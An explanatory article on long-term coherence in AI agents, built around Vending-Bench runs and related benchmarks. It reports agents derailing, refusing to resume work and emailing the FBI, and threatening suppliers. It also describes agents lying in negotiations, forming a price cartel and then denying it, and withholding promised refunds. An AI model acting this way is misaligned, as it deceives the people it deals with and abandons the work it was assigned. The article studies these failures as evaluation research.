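# Can AI agents stay coherent over runs that last for days?

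## What does it mean for an agent to stay coherent, and how is that different from doing a hard task?

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, do a job by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending email and searching the web. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each answer, an agent keeps acting until the job is done or something stops it. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026), a guide for software engineers, describes agents meant to make progress on one goal over hours, days or weeks.

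A job that lasts for days can fail because the work is too hard, as when an agent cannot find the bug it has to fix. It can also fail when every step is easy. For example, the agent may reorder goods that are already on their way, act on a delivery that has not arrived, or stop working with most of the job undone. Researchers call the ability to avoid this second kind of failure long-term coherence.

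### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works, and the design is typical. The software first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model. The model produces new tokens that form either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the software executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the whole lengthened prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a message without a tool call.

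The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, calls this statelessness and treats it as the reason agents need memory systems. At step 500, an agent can access what happened at step 20 only if the prompt still contains it or a tool can fetch it from a file.

The prompt cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (input and output together) it can use in one call. As Bolin points out, a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which can exhaust the window. The software must then shorten the history, for instance by replacing the older part with a summary (called compaction), or start a new instance of the model with an empty window and some notes.

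The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory, and restarts it when necessary. A run is everything the agent does from when it starts on a goal until it stops or someone stops it. A session is the part of a run that one model instance does within one context window, so a long run may consist of many sessions in sequence. The difficulty, according to the AI company Anthropic as quoted by VentureBeat, is that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". Osmani repeats Anthropic's comparison to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

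Sources use "session" in different ways. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses it to mean the log of everything that has happened, which is stored outside the context window and remains available after that window ends. The narrower sense, a single context window, is more useful for thinking about coherence because the boundary between two context windows is an obvious place for an agent to lose track of its work.

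Anthropic also observes that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do by itself. Any test of a long run therefore tests the model and the harness together, and a model may stay coherent only because it has a good notes file.

### Four ways to measure length

Saying that an agent "worked for a week" could mean several things. Human time is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. Wall-clock time is how long the agent runs in real time. Simulated time is how many days pass inside a test environment, where the software can advance the calendar at any speed. A run can also be measured in steps or tokens, which is closest to what the model processes.

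A run can be much longer in simulated time than in real time. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending-machine business for up to 2,000 messages per run. Most runs took 5 to 10 hours of real time, but the longest reached 222 simulated days, because each tool call moved the simulated clock forward by between five minutes and five hours and the agent could also skip to the next morning. A human volunteer played the same game for five hours and got through 67 simulated days.

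Most runs used around 25 million tokens, but most of those tokens were the same text read repeatedly. The loop sends the history again at every step, and the agent saw at most the latest 30,000 tokens of it at a time. If each step adds the same amount of text and nothing is dropped, the total sent over *n* steps grows in proportion to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, roughly the square of the run's length.

### What a 16-hour time horizon measures

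The best-known measure of the length of tasks AI systems can complete comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the number comes about. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.) It then runs an agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success as a function of the human time. With *t* for the human time and *h* for the horizon, the curve has the form

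p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the probability is one half, whatever β is. Take a model with a horizon of 16 hours and, for simplicity, β = 1. The curve predicts success on 80% of attempts at 4-hour tasks and on 20% of attempts at 64-hour tasks.

This formula does not include the agent's own running time, so "16 hours" does not mean that the model ran for 16 hours, or that it could. METR says plainly that the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act alone. It expresses how hard a task is, measured in human working time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go and have less to look up. An agent working at four times human speed would finish a 16-hour task in four hours. In a METR note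 on the measure's limits (2026), one of the original paper's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

An agent built on GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people that long. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of that 50% success rate therefore reflects which tasks the model can do at all.

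These estimates are also rough. METR originally put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and has since corrected a fitting error that affected its measurements. It now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly self-contained software work. When METR applied the method to using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, so we can't assume that a horizon measured on programming applies to running a shop.

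### Ten days of work that take four hours

A task can be easy and still run too long to fit in one context window. Suppose a shop owner sets an agent to check a stock level every hour for ten days and to reorder when it runs low. Each check would take a person one minute, so the 240 checks amount to four hours of human work. If each check adds 1,500 tokens to the history, the whole history comes to 360,000 tokens, and a context window of 200,000 tokens fills up after 133 checks, on the sixth day.

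Suppose an agent takes 18 hours and about 3,000 tool calls to write a program that would take a skilled programmer three 40-hour weeks. The program would take a person thirty times as long as the stock job, but the agent's run on the stock job lasts more than thirteen times as long as its run on the program.

| | Stock checks (invented) | Program (invented) | A Vending-Bench run |
|---|---|---|---|
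| Human time | 4 hours | 120 hours | 5 hours for one player, who reached day 67 |
| Wall-clock time | 240 hours | 18 hours | 5 to 10 hours for most runs |
| Simulated time | none | none | up to 222 days |
| Steps | 240 checks | 3,000 tool calls | up to 2,000 messages |

The stock job is a four-hour task in METR's sense only if its parts depend on each other. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. By the same reasoning, 240 unconnected stock readings are a one-minute task done 240 times.

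But the readings are somewhat connected. If the agent ordered sixty cans on Tuesday for delivery on Friday, a low reading on Wednesday calls for no action, but someone who didn't know about the order would order again. A short note would prevent this, as long as the agent writes it, reads it, and crosses it out when the cans arrive. What little difficulty the job has lies almost entirely in keeping track of such things, and a time horizon estimated from software tasks that people complete as fast as possible gives little indication of whether an agent will manage it.

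### What coherence is

An agent stays coherent if its actions remain consistent with its goal, the true state of the world and its earlier decisions throughout a run. In the stock job, an agent that drops the checks and starts redesigning the shop has departed from its goal. One that tries to put cans on the shelf on Thursday, when they are still in a lorry, is wrong about the state of the world. One that switches suppliers on Monday for a good reason, then switches back on Wednesday because the reason is no longer in its context, has contradicted its own decision.

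Luo and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their survey, between consistency of state and consistency of goals. State includes both the agent's picture of the external world and the continuity of its reasoning. For goals, they describe agents whose actions each fit well with the one before but lead away from the overall objective. Language models are good at local consistency within a context window, but an agent can still write a sensible e-mail about an order that does not exist, so fluent text is poor evidence of coherence in this sense.

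Under this definition, a coherent agent can still make mistakes and change its mind. A wrong guess about a delivery date does little harm if the agent checks the inventory an hour later and corrects itself. A coherent agent can also fail at its task. It may work on a mathematical proof for two days, keep careful notes of what it has tried, and fail because the proof is too hard for it.

In practice, the two kinds of failure are harder to separate than these examples suggest, because many hard tasks also require coherence. METR's typical example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. A long time horizon is therefore some evidence of coherence, at least over the number of steps such a task involves. Osmani goes further and groups coherence, planning and recovery from wrong turns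 together as "long-horizon reasoning", with METR's time horizon as the way to track it. He thinks keeping an agent running for days depends mainly on the harness.

### How coherence came to look like a missing ingredient

The contrary idea, that coherence might be a distinct thing AI systems lacked, owes much of its popularity to a podcast. In the May 2024 interview *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel suggested to Schulman, who then led OpenAI's work on training models after their initial training on web text, that models were already very capable token by token. Patel thought they weren't more useful because five minutes later the code they wrote would no longer fit the project's broader goal. He asked whether something at human level would follow immediately if training on long tasks fixed that.

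Schulman expected training on longer projects to make models a lot better, and he thought that some improvement on long tasks "might go quite far". But he also expected other deficits to remain, perhaps in taste or in dealing with ambiguity, and he did not think a little more coherence would be enough to reach human-level AI. He also gave a reason to doubt that persistence is a separate faculty. People probably use the same mental machinery to plan for next month and for ten years ahead, he said, and models might likewise have capabilities that work at several timescales.

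In February 2025 Backlund and Petersson, the founders of Andon Labs, credited Schulman with speculating that long-term coherence was "the missing piece" between impressive models and useful digital co-workers. Schulman's own claim was weaker, and the premise had been Patel's, but their idea for testing it does not depend on the attribution. METR had found that models gain far less than people do from extra time, though it used very complex research tasks, which mix difficulty with length. Backlund and Petersson proposed to make every sub-task simple and the run long, so that failures would reflect length more than difficulty. The separation is imperfect, since choosing prices and suppliers well takes some business sense even when placing an order is trivial, but it allows experiments to address the central question.

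The question is whether staying coherent over time is a separate capability. If it is, a model could solve problems that take an expert a day and still be unable to run a vending machine for a year, and longer time horizons alone would not fix this. If coherence instead comes with the ability to complete tasks that take people a long time, the models with the longest time horizons should also be the ones that stay coherent over long runs of easy work.

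## How do agents derail when every step is easy?

Backlund and Petersson wanted a job that was long but not hard, so they chose running a vending machine. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Backlund describes it as probably the simplest business an agent could run. The best models they tested in February 2025 could do every part of the job and sometimes earned more than a person did. In other runs the same models sold nothing, often because they misread a delivery date and never got back to work.

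### The simulated business

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to keep the machine at its location. The machine has twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones. To fill them, the agent finds wholesalers with a search engine and e-mails them orders that list the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes the suppliers' replies using real information about each company. The goods reach the agent's storage a few days later, and the agent gets an e-mail saying they have arrived.

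The main agent delegates physical work to a sub-agent, a second AI agent that stands in for a human worker or a robot. The sub-agent can move goods from storage into the machine, collect the cash, set prices and list what the machine holds. The main agent gives it instructions in plain text and can ask it afterwards what it did. Every morning the main agent gets a list of what customers bought and any new e-mail. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, weekday, season, weather and range of products.

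The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it has three tools for keeping notes: a scratchpad for free text, a store that files entries under labels, and a database it can search by meaning. Backlund and Petersson set no explicit limit on how much these hold.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at that point, which counts its cash, any cash still in the machine, and unsold goods at the wholesale price. Each model got five runs, and one person who had never seen the task played for five hours through a chat interface.

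### High averages, and runs without a sale

| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 | 73% |
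| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 0 | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 104 | 0 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 118 | 118 | 16% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, ended with an average net worth of $2,218, more than two and a half times the human's. But it made a profit in only three of its five runs. The other two ended with between $476 and $500 each, so the three profitable runs must have averaged about $3,370.

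In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the stock of each product and how fast it sold, and noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the human player did not discover. It also made mistakes, such as ordering new goods when it could have restocked from storage. Its failed runs are hard to explain by lack of ability, because a model that can find a weekly pattern in sales data can also put cans in a machine.

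Net worth is a poor measure of these failures. The lowest Sonnet result, $476, equals the starting money minus twelve daily fees, so that run may have sold nothing. GPT-4o's worst run ended lower, at $266, even though GPT-4o sold at least 108 units in every run. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending benchmark, argues more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

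Agents also became less active over time. For every model, sales stopped on average before the run ended, and daily tool use fell markedly after about 120 simulated days. Part of that drop comes from how Backlund and Petersson averaged the data, since fewer runs were still going by then. But o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, also went through long stretches of doing little except skipping to the next day, and its net worth fell as it kept paying fees. When Backlund and Petersson set the fee to zero for GPT-4o mini, the agent sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting from one day to the next.

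### From a delivery date to the FBI

The more dramatic failures are derailments, in which an agent stops doing productive work for a long time, usually after forming a mistaken belief about its situation. In Vending-Bench, most derailments start with a supplier's e-mail that confirms an order and gives an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent treats the goods as delivered, although they may not arrive until later in the day. It tells the sub-agent to restock the machine, and the sub-agent returns an error because the goods aren't in storage.

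The agent now has to explain the error. The goods are late, and it could find this out by waiting for the e-mail that announces their arrival or by checking the storage again in the afternoon. Instead it settles on another explanation, such as a technical breakdown or a dishonest supplier. Its next actions address a problem that doesn't exist, so they fail, and the agent responds as though the problem had got worse.

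The best-known case is a Claude 3.5 Sonnet run of about 18 simulated days. The agent tried to stock goods that had not arrived. It also misread a rule, believing the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the rule was ten days in a row without paying the fee. By message 190 it was searching the web for emergency contacts, and three messages later it wrote to an executive team that did not exist. At message 245 it announced that the business was closing.

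The simulation has no way to close the business, so it kept charging the $2 fee. The agent treated the charges as theft. At message 311 it complained to "all departments" about unauthorised fees, and at message 359 it addressed a report of "ongoing cyber financial crime" to the FBI.

When an agent replies without using a tool, the Vending-Bench software sends a standard message asking it to continue its mission. From message 391 on, this agent refused, saying the business was dead and the FBI had its assets. By message 430 it was citing the laws of physics. It never resumed work, and the run ended at message 1,076.

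CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* reports that the e-mails never left the simulation. In the same report, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, attributes a sense of moral responsibility to the model. The log supports a simpler explanation. The agent concluded that the business had closed because it had sent e-mails announcing the closure, and it treated the continuing fee as a crime when the fee was evidence that the business was still open. Reporting the charges would have made some sense if the business really had closed.

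Other agents formed different false beliefs. In another Sonnet run, the agent blamed its poor sales on a bad location and began looking into permits for a new one, when in fact sales were poor because it had not understood how to stock the machine. A Gemini 1.5 Pro agent wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day, shortening its legal deadlines from thirty days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

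The worst o3-mini run began with the same delivery mistake but ended differently. After searching for someone who could resolve the problem, the agent stopped calling its tools correctly. To move to the next day, it had to make a tool call in the proper format, as it had done earlier in the run. Instead it wrote in ordinary text that it was advancing to the next day. The software replied with its reminder, and the agent wrote much the same sentence again. This continued for about 1,300 messages, roughly half of them reminders, until the run ended. Only tool use moves the simulated clock, so no day passed and the agent could sell nothing.

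A Gemini 2.0 Flash run shows that an agent could recover after derailing. At message 245 the agent declared that the business had failed and stopped working. More than 700 messages later it was still answering the reminders, by then with pleas for something to do and a third-person story about itself. In the story the agent checked its inbox, and by message 1,081 it had noticed the date of an e-mail it had already seen. The date showed that the goods had arrived after it had tried to stock them. It then asked the sub-agent to restock and made some sales.

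### Why the false belief lasts

Agents on other kinds of work also overlook evidence they already have. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

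They also describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. As in the vending runs, each step was easy, but the agent never checked the belief its waiting depended on.

A language model annotated the logs in this study, so the percentages are only as accurate as its reading of them. Most of the runs were short, with a median of 33 steps in one large group and 9 in another. Evidently, agents can adopt a false belief and ignore the evidence against it even in short runs, though a longer run gives them more opportunities to do so and more time to act on the belief.

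Whether an agent recovers from a mistake seems to depend heavily on the feedback it gets. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. Agents that made a first mistake failed the task 69.5% of the time, and a wrong step made the next step more than ten times as likely to be wrong. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

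Programming agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors and passing tests confirmed the repairs. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something had gone wrong, but solved the task only 19% of the time. The vending agents were in a similar position, because the restocking error showed that there was a problem but not that the goods were merely late. The comparison is limited because many of the tasks in this study are hard, and an agent may fail to recover simply because it can't solve the problem.

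*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), another study of failures on long tasks, describes a kind of confirmation bias. An agent makes an assumption early, relies on it for many steps and treats later results as support for it. Its actions remain consistent with each other but no longer fit the environment. The agent loop may strengthen this effect, because the agent's own messages become part of its next input. One of the Latent Space hosts suggested that this happened in the FBI run, in which the model kept trying to quit and kept seeing the same charge.

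### Did full memory cause the breakdowns?

The context window is an obvious possible cause. Models may handle long inputs badly, and an agent may lose facts once old messages drop out of the window. Backlund and Petersson suggest in their abstract that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits, but their main test addresses only input length.

For each model, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the history reached 30,000 tokens and stopped growing.

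| | Memory full (day) | Sales stop (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would mean none. The researchers argue that if a growing input were the whole explanation, performance should fall while the input is still growing. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. All the models could also accept at least 100,000 tokens of input, far more than they received.

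With only nine points, a standard 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.167 runs from about −0.56 to 0.75, so the relationship could be anything from fairly strongly negative to strongly positive. The result also depends on a single model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, without which the correlation is 0.81. That model's mean and lowest results are identical in the results table, which suggests that its row may describe only one run.

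The higher figure wouldn't show that full memory causes breakdowns either. An agent that produces a lot of text each simulated day fills its memory early. It may also use up its 2,000 messages in fewer days and so stop selling sooner. The day its memory fills and the day its sales stop could then be correlated across runs even if a full memory did no harm.

Averages for whole models also obscure what happens within a run. Suppose full memory causes every breakdown in two models. One fills its memory on day 20 but lasts another 60 days because it keeps good notes, while the other fills its memory on day 60 and lasts only 20 more. Both stop selling on day 80, so comparing the models shows no link between when memory fills and when sales stop. Detecting the link would require checking whether derailments become more frequent within individual runs after memory fills.

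Changing the memory size directly is a better test. Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with more memory did worse. This counts against the idea that a larger window would have solved the problem, but it also suggests that longer inputs do some harm. The evidence is thin because each setting had only five runs of one fairly weak model, and at the standard size only two of the five ended in profit.

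Neither test rules out damage from lost information. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped, on average, after the memory had filled and old messages were dropping out. The agents could have used their notes to make up for this, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never retrieved the long daily summaries it wrote to its scratchpad. But an agent can also mistake an expected delivery for a completed one while the e-mail is still in its memory, so a derailment can start without forgetting, though forgetting may make recovery harder.

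Backlund later gave a different account from the paper's. In the Latent Space interview, he said the main lesson was that very full context windows "crashed the models, sort of", at a time when AI companies were not yet training for long contexts. He was recalling this more than a year later and offered no new analysis to support it.

### Five runs, one player and a cap on messages

The study's five runs per model are enough to show that derailments happen, but too few to show how often. If a model makes a profit in three of five runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A model that derails in 20% of its runs on average would still have about a one-in-three chance of completing five runs without derailing. o3-mini made a profit in four runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three, a difference that could easily be luck.

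The human result comes from one person playing once. Backlund and Petersson expect people to vary much less than the models, partly because the player thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they played. That is plausible, but one successful run can't establish it, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet had three successful runs and its results still varied. The player also stopped at day 67, when the five hours ran out, so the study has no evidence of how a person would do on day 150.

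The cap on messages makes the scores harder to compare. An agent that checks its stock carefully uses more messages per simulated day, so it has fewer days to sell. One that keeps skipping ahead gets through many days but may do little in them. Final net worth depends on an agent's pace as well as its judgement. Backlund and Petersson later replaced the test with a version that lasts a simulated year, and Backlund says newer models now survive the whole year.

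Many of the derailments also share one trigger, the gap between the morning of the delivery date and the arrival of the goods. If the instructions had said that deliveries come later in the day, many of these derailments might have been prevented, so the frequency of derailment in Vending-Bench depends partly on this one detail. The environment is harder to blame for what agents did next. Claude 3.5 Haiku spent most of its run threatening a supplier who had sent the goods, which it would have found by checking the storage again.

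## Do newer models still lose the thread over a simulated year?

Models released later in 2025 did much better on the original Vending-Bench, mainly because their worst runs were much less bad. According to leaderboard figures on the news site Aigazine, xAI's Grok 4 ended with an average net worth of $4,694 and never finished a run below $3,333. It kept selling for 324 simulated days, or 99.5% of its run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the earlier models, stopped selling 82% of the way through on average, and its worst run ended at $476.

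Grok 4 scored higher partly because it moved through the simulated year faster. Both models had the same cap of 2,000 messages, but Grok 4's runs lasted about 326 days and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about 124, so Grok 4 had more than twice as many days to sell. Newer models also didn't always score higher. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged $3,579, while Claude Opus 4 averaged $2,077, slightly less than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

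### A full year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs then built a harder version, Vending-Bench 2. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the agent runs its vending machine for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers ask for refunds. Each model's score is its average final account balance over five runs, and the agent is told to do whatever it takes to maximise that balance. Unsold stock no longer counts, so a good agent has to notice that the year is ending and stop ordering in time.

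In a later talk, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson also presented the test as a way to find out whether skills that models learn from training on code carry over to running a business, where the agent must find suppliers, haggle, understand demand, set prices and keep these decisions consistent over time. He estimated that a Vending-Bench run is ten to a hundred times as long as some other long-horizon evaluations, though he admitted that he had not surveyed them all and that Claude had drawn his graph.

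The best scores rose quickly. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached $8,018 in February 2026, beating the previous record of $5,478 set by Google's Gemini 3. Claude Opus 5 set a new record of $11,182 at the end of July 2026. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, and Opus 5's score is about 18% of that. The $63,000 is only an estimate, whereas the human score in the first Vending-Bench came from someone who actually played.

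A high average also doesn't mean that every run went well. A mean of $11,182 could come from five similar runs, or from four runs near $14,000 and one that collapsed. The original leaderboard listed each model's worst run next to its average, which is more useful for judging coherence than the average alone.

### Which test produced the $11,182?

Press reports disagree about which version of the test produced the Opus 5 record, because Andon Labs published it together with results from a competitive version. In that version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models each run a machine and compete for the same customers, who almost always pick the cheapest option. The agents can write to one another, trade goods and report unfair behaviour.

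TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes the $11,182 to a year of competition, but TechFeed, a Japanese-language technology site, attributes it to Opus 5's five runs on the single-agent Vending-Bench 2. TechFeed gives the Arena averages as about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

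TechFeed's version is almost certainly right, because TechRepublic itself reports that GPT-5.6 Sol won the Arena. If Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 there, the winner would presumably have earned more and taken the record.

On these figures, Opus 5 earned 37% less in the Arena than it did alone. It had to share customers and match other agents' prices, which is enough to lower its balance, and nothing suggests that it lost coherence more often when it had rivals.

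### What else the balance rewards

A high balance is fairly good evidence of coherence, since an agent that stops working in its second month can't earn $11,000. A low balance is much harder to interpret, because a coherent agent can also earn less by negotiating poorly. Suppose two equally coherent agents each sell 5,000 bottles in a year at $2.50 and never forget to restock. If one pays its supplier $1.50 a bottle and the other negotiates the price down to 75 cents, they make $5,000 and $8,750 before fees.

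The agents sometimes negotiate dishonestly. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 won a 40% price cut by falsely claiming to be a loyal customer, and TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 invented competing quotes. Futurism reports that in the Arena, Opus 4.6 organised a price cartel that raised bottled water to $3 and deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, then denied it several simulated months later. The agent could have been lying again or could have lost the record of what it had done, and its balance would be the same in both cases.

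TechCrunch, quoted in Reece (2026), described an agent breaking a pricing agreement that it had proposed itself. The agents were all buying drinks at $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol suggested that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller in a market where most customers buy from the cheapest. Breaking the agreement was dishonest but consistent with the agent's goal and the state of the market, so it is not a sign of lost coherence.

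Refunds attracted the most attention and probably mattered least. Slides that AI Engineer published show Opus 4.6 debating whether to send a customer a promised $3.50 refund and deciding not to. TechRepublic reports that over six Arena runs, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, yet GPT-5.6 Sol still won. The difference was about $108 a run, or 1.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's average balance, which is far less than a discount on every purchase would save over a year.

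The refund e-mails also show that an agent may ignore complaints deliberately, not because it has forgotten them. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring them would save money and tokens, since it saw no clear penalty. It had kept track of its goal well enough to conclude that the complaints didn't affect that goal.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, gave a clearer case of an agent contradicting itself. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model rules out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, without being told to drop this rule, it considers offering a competitor a price-fixing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". Such a reversal doesn't count as a failure in the final balance, and may even increase it.

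### Newer models that earned less

Newer models did not always earn more. Claude Opus 4.8, which followed Opus 4.7 in May 2026, did much worse than previous Opus and Sonnet models, and Fable 5 also finished below Opus 4.7. This means that coherence did not improve with each release, that the balance depends on more than coherence, or both.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. In the Arena, it charged much more for a Coke than its competitors did and refused to lower the price when sales stopped, because it was pursuing "premium positioning".

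Most of this looks like weak business sense, plausibly caused by a change in the model's training. Anthropic had left out a component, used for Opus 4.7, that covered business skills and robustness against hostile agents, after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour. A model with less practice against dishonest counterparts will probably lose more money to them, even if it remembers what it is doing.

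But two of the problems do resemble a loss of coherence. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, although restocking is one of the easiest parts of the job. It also rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept roughly a dozen overlapping notes. Two of them, "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE", both covered the state of its business, so it had to guess which was current.

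Andon Labs suspected that Opus 4.8 was reasoning too much. Developers can set how much reasoning text a model produces before it acts, and Opus 4.8 did far better at the "High" setting than at "Max", though still worse than Opus 4.7. At "Max" it used about five times as many reasoning tokens and had more than twice as many compactions. Each compaction can lose details, so Andon Labs proposed that the agent remembered things for longer when it reasoned less.

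The hypothesis fits the numbers, but the comparison changes two things at once. Longer reasoning may itself lead to worse decisions, for example by producing elaborate justifications for an expensive Coke. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the effort at "Max" and enlarging the context window. The effect also didn't recur with the next model, Fable 5, whose results were roughly the same at every effort level and well below those of Opus 4.7. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 initially listed "max" as its best setting on Vending-Bench, but Anthropic corrected this to "high" two days later.

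### A shop with 730 decision windows

Balances alone can't show whether an agent kept working. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also recorded when agents acted. The researchers, from Alibaba and three Chinese universities, simulated an online shop for 365 days using real data on 98,843 products from Alibaba's wholesale marketplace, 1688. The simulation advances hour by hour, and the agent gets a decision window every twelve hours, or 730 in the year. In each window it sees a short report on the shop and can use 26 tools, for instance to search for products, list them, change prices or check orders.

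The agent starts with RMB 2,000 in cash and a deposit of RMB 1,000, and can list up to 50 products. It keeps no stock, so the shop buys each item from the supplier as soon as a customer orders it, and gets the money back up to a week after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews also arrive late, and many of them bring fines. Too many problems lower the shop's rating, which reduces demand for all its products. The agent therefore has to connect a bad review with a choice it made many windows earlier.

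The simulation also penalises neglect directly. A new listing becomes more visible over its first 14 days and then fades. For a listing that is *a* days old, with *a* greater than 14, visibility as a share of its peak is

0.10 + 0.90 × e^(−0.0092(a − 14))

This gives about 55% on day 89 and about 30% on day 180. Even if a product still sells well, an agent that leaves it alone for half a year loses most of that product's customers unless seasonal demand makes up the difference.

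Shi and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses, running each combination three times, for 48 runs. ReAct, a minimal harness, offers only the shop's tools, including one document for notes. When the history reaches 160,000 tokens, the software reminds the model to save what matters, then deletes all but the latest 30,000. Hermes adds code execution, planning tools, a separate memory and the ability to write reusable procedures. It also summarises old history.

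For comparison, three people with no e-commerce experience each ran the shop for the same simulated year, spread over five calendar days. The researchers also wrote a simple program that checks the shop daily, removes products that have supplier problems or haven't sold for seven days, and adds replacements using keywords from a daily market report.

### Activity and earnings

The people ended with RMB 217,610 on average. The best combination, Alibaba's own Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, reached RMB 59,460, or 27.3% of the human average. Even the weakest combination more than doubled its starting money on average.

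To measure persistence, Shi and colleagues define the Sustained Window Rate, which describes an agent's least active month. Let *x* be 1 for a window in which the agent makes at least one tool call that concerns the shop, and 0 otherwise. Thirty days contain 60 windows, so

SWR = the smallest value of (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₆₀) / 60 over all 30-day periods in the year.

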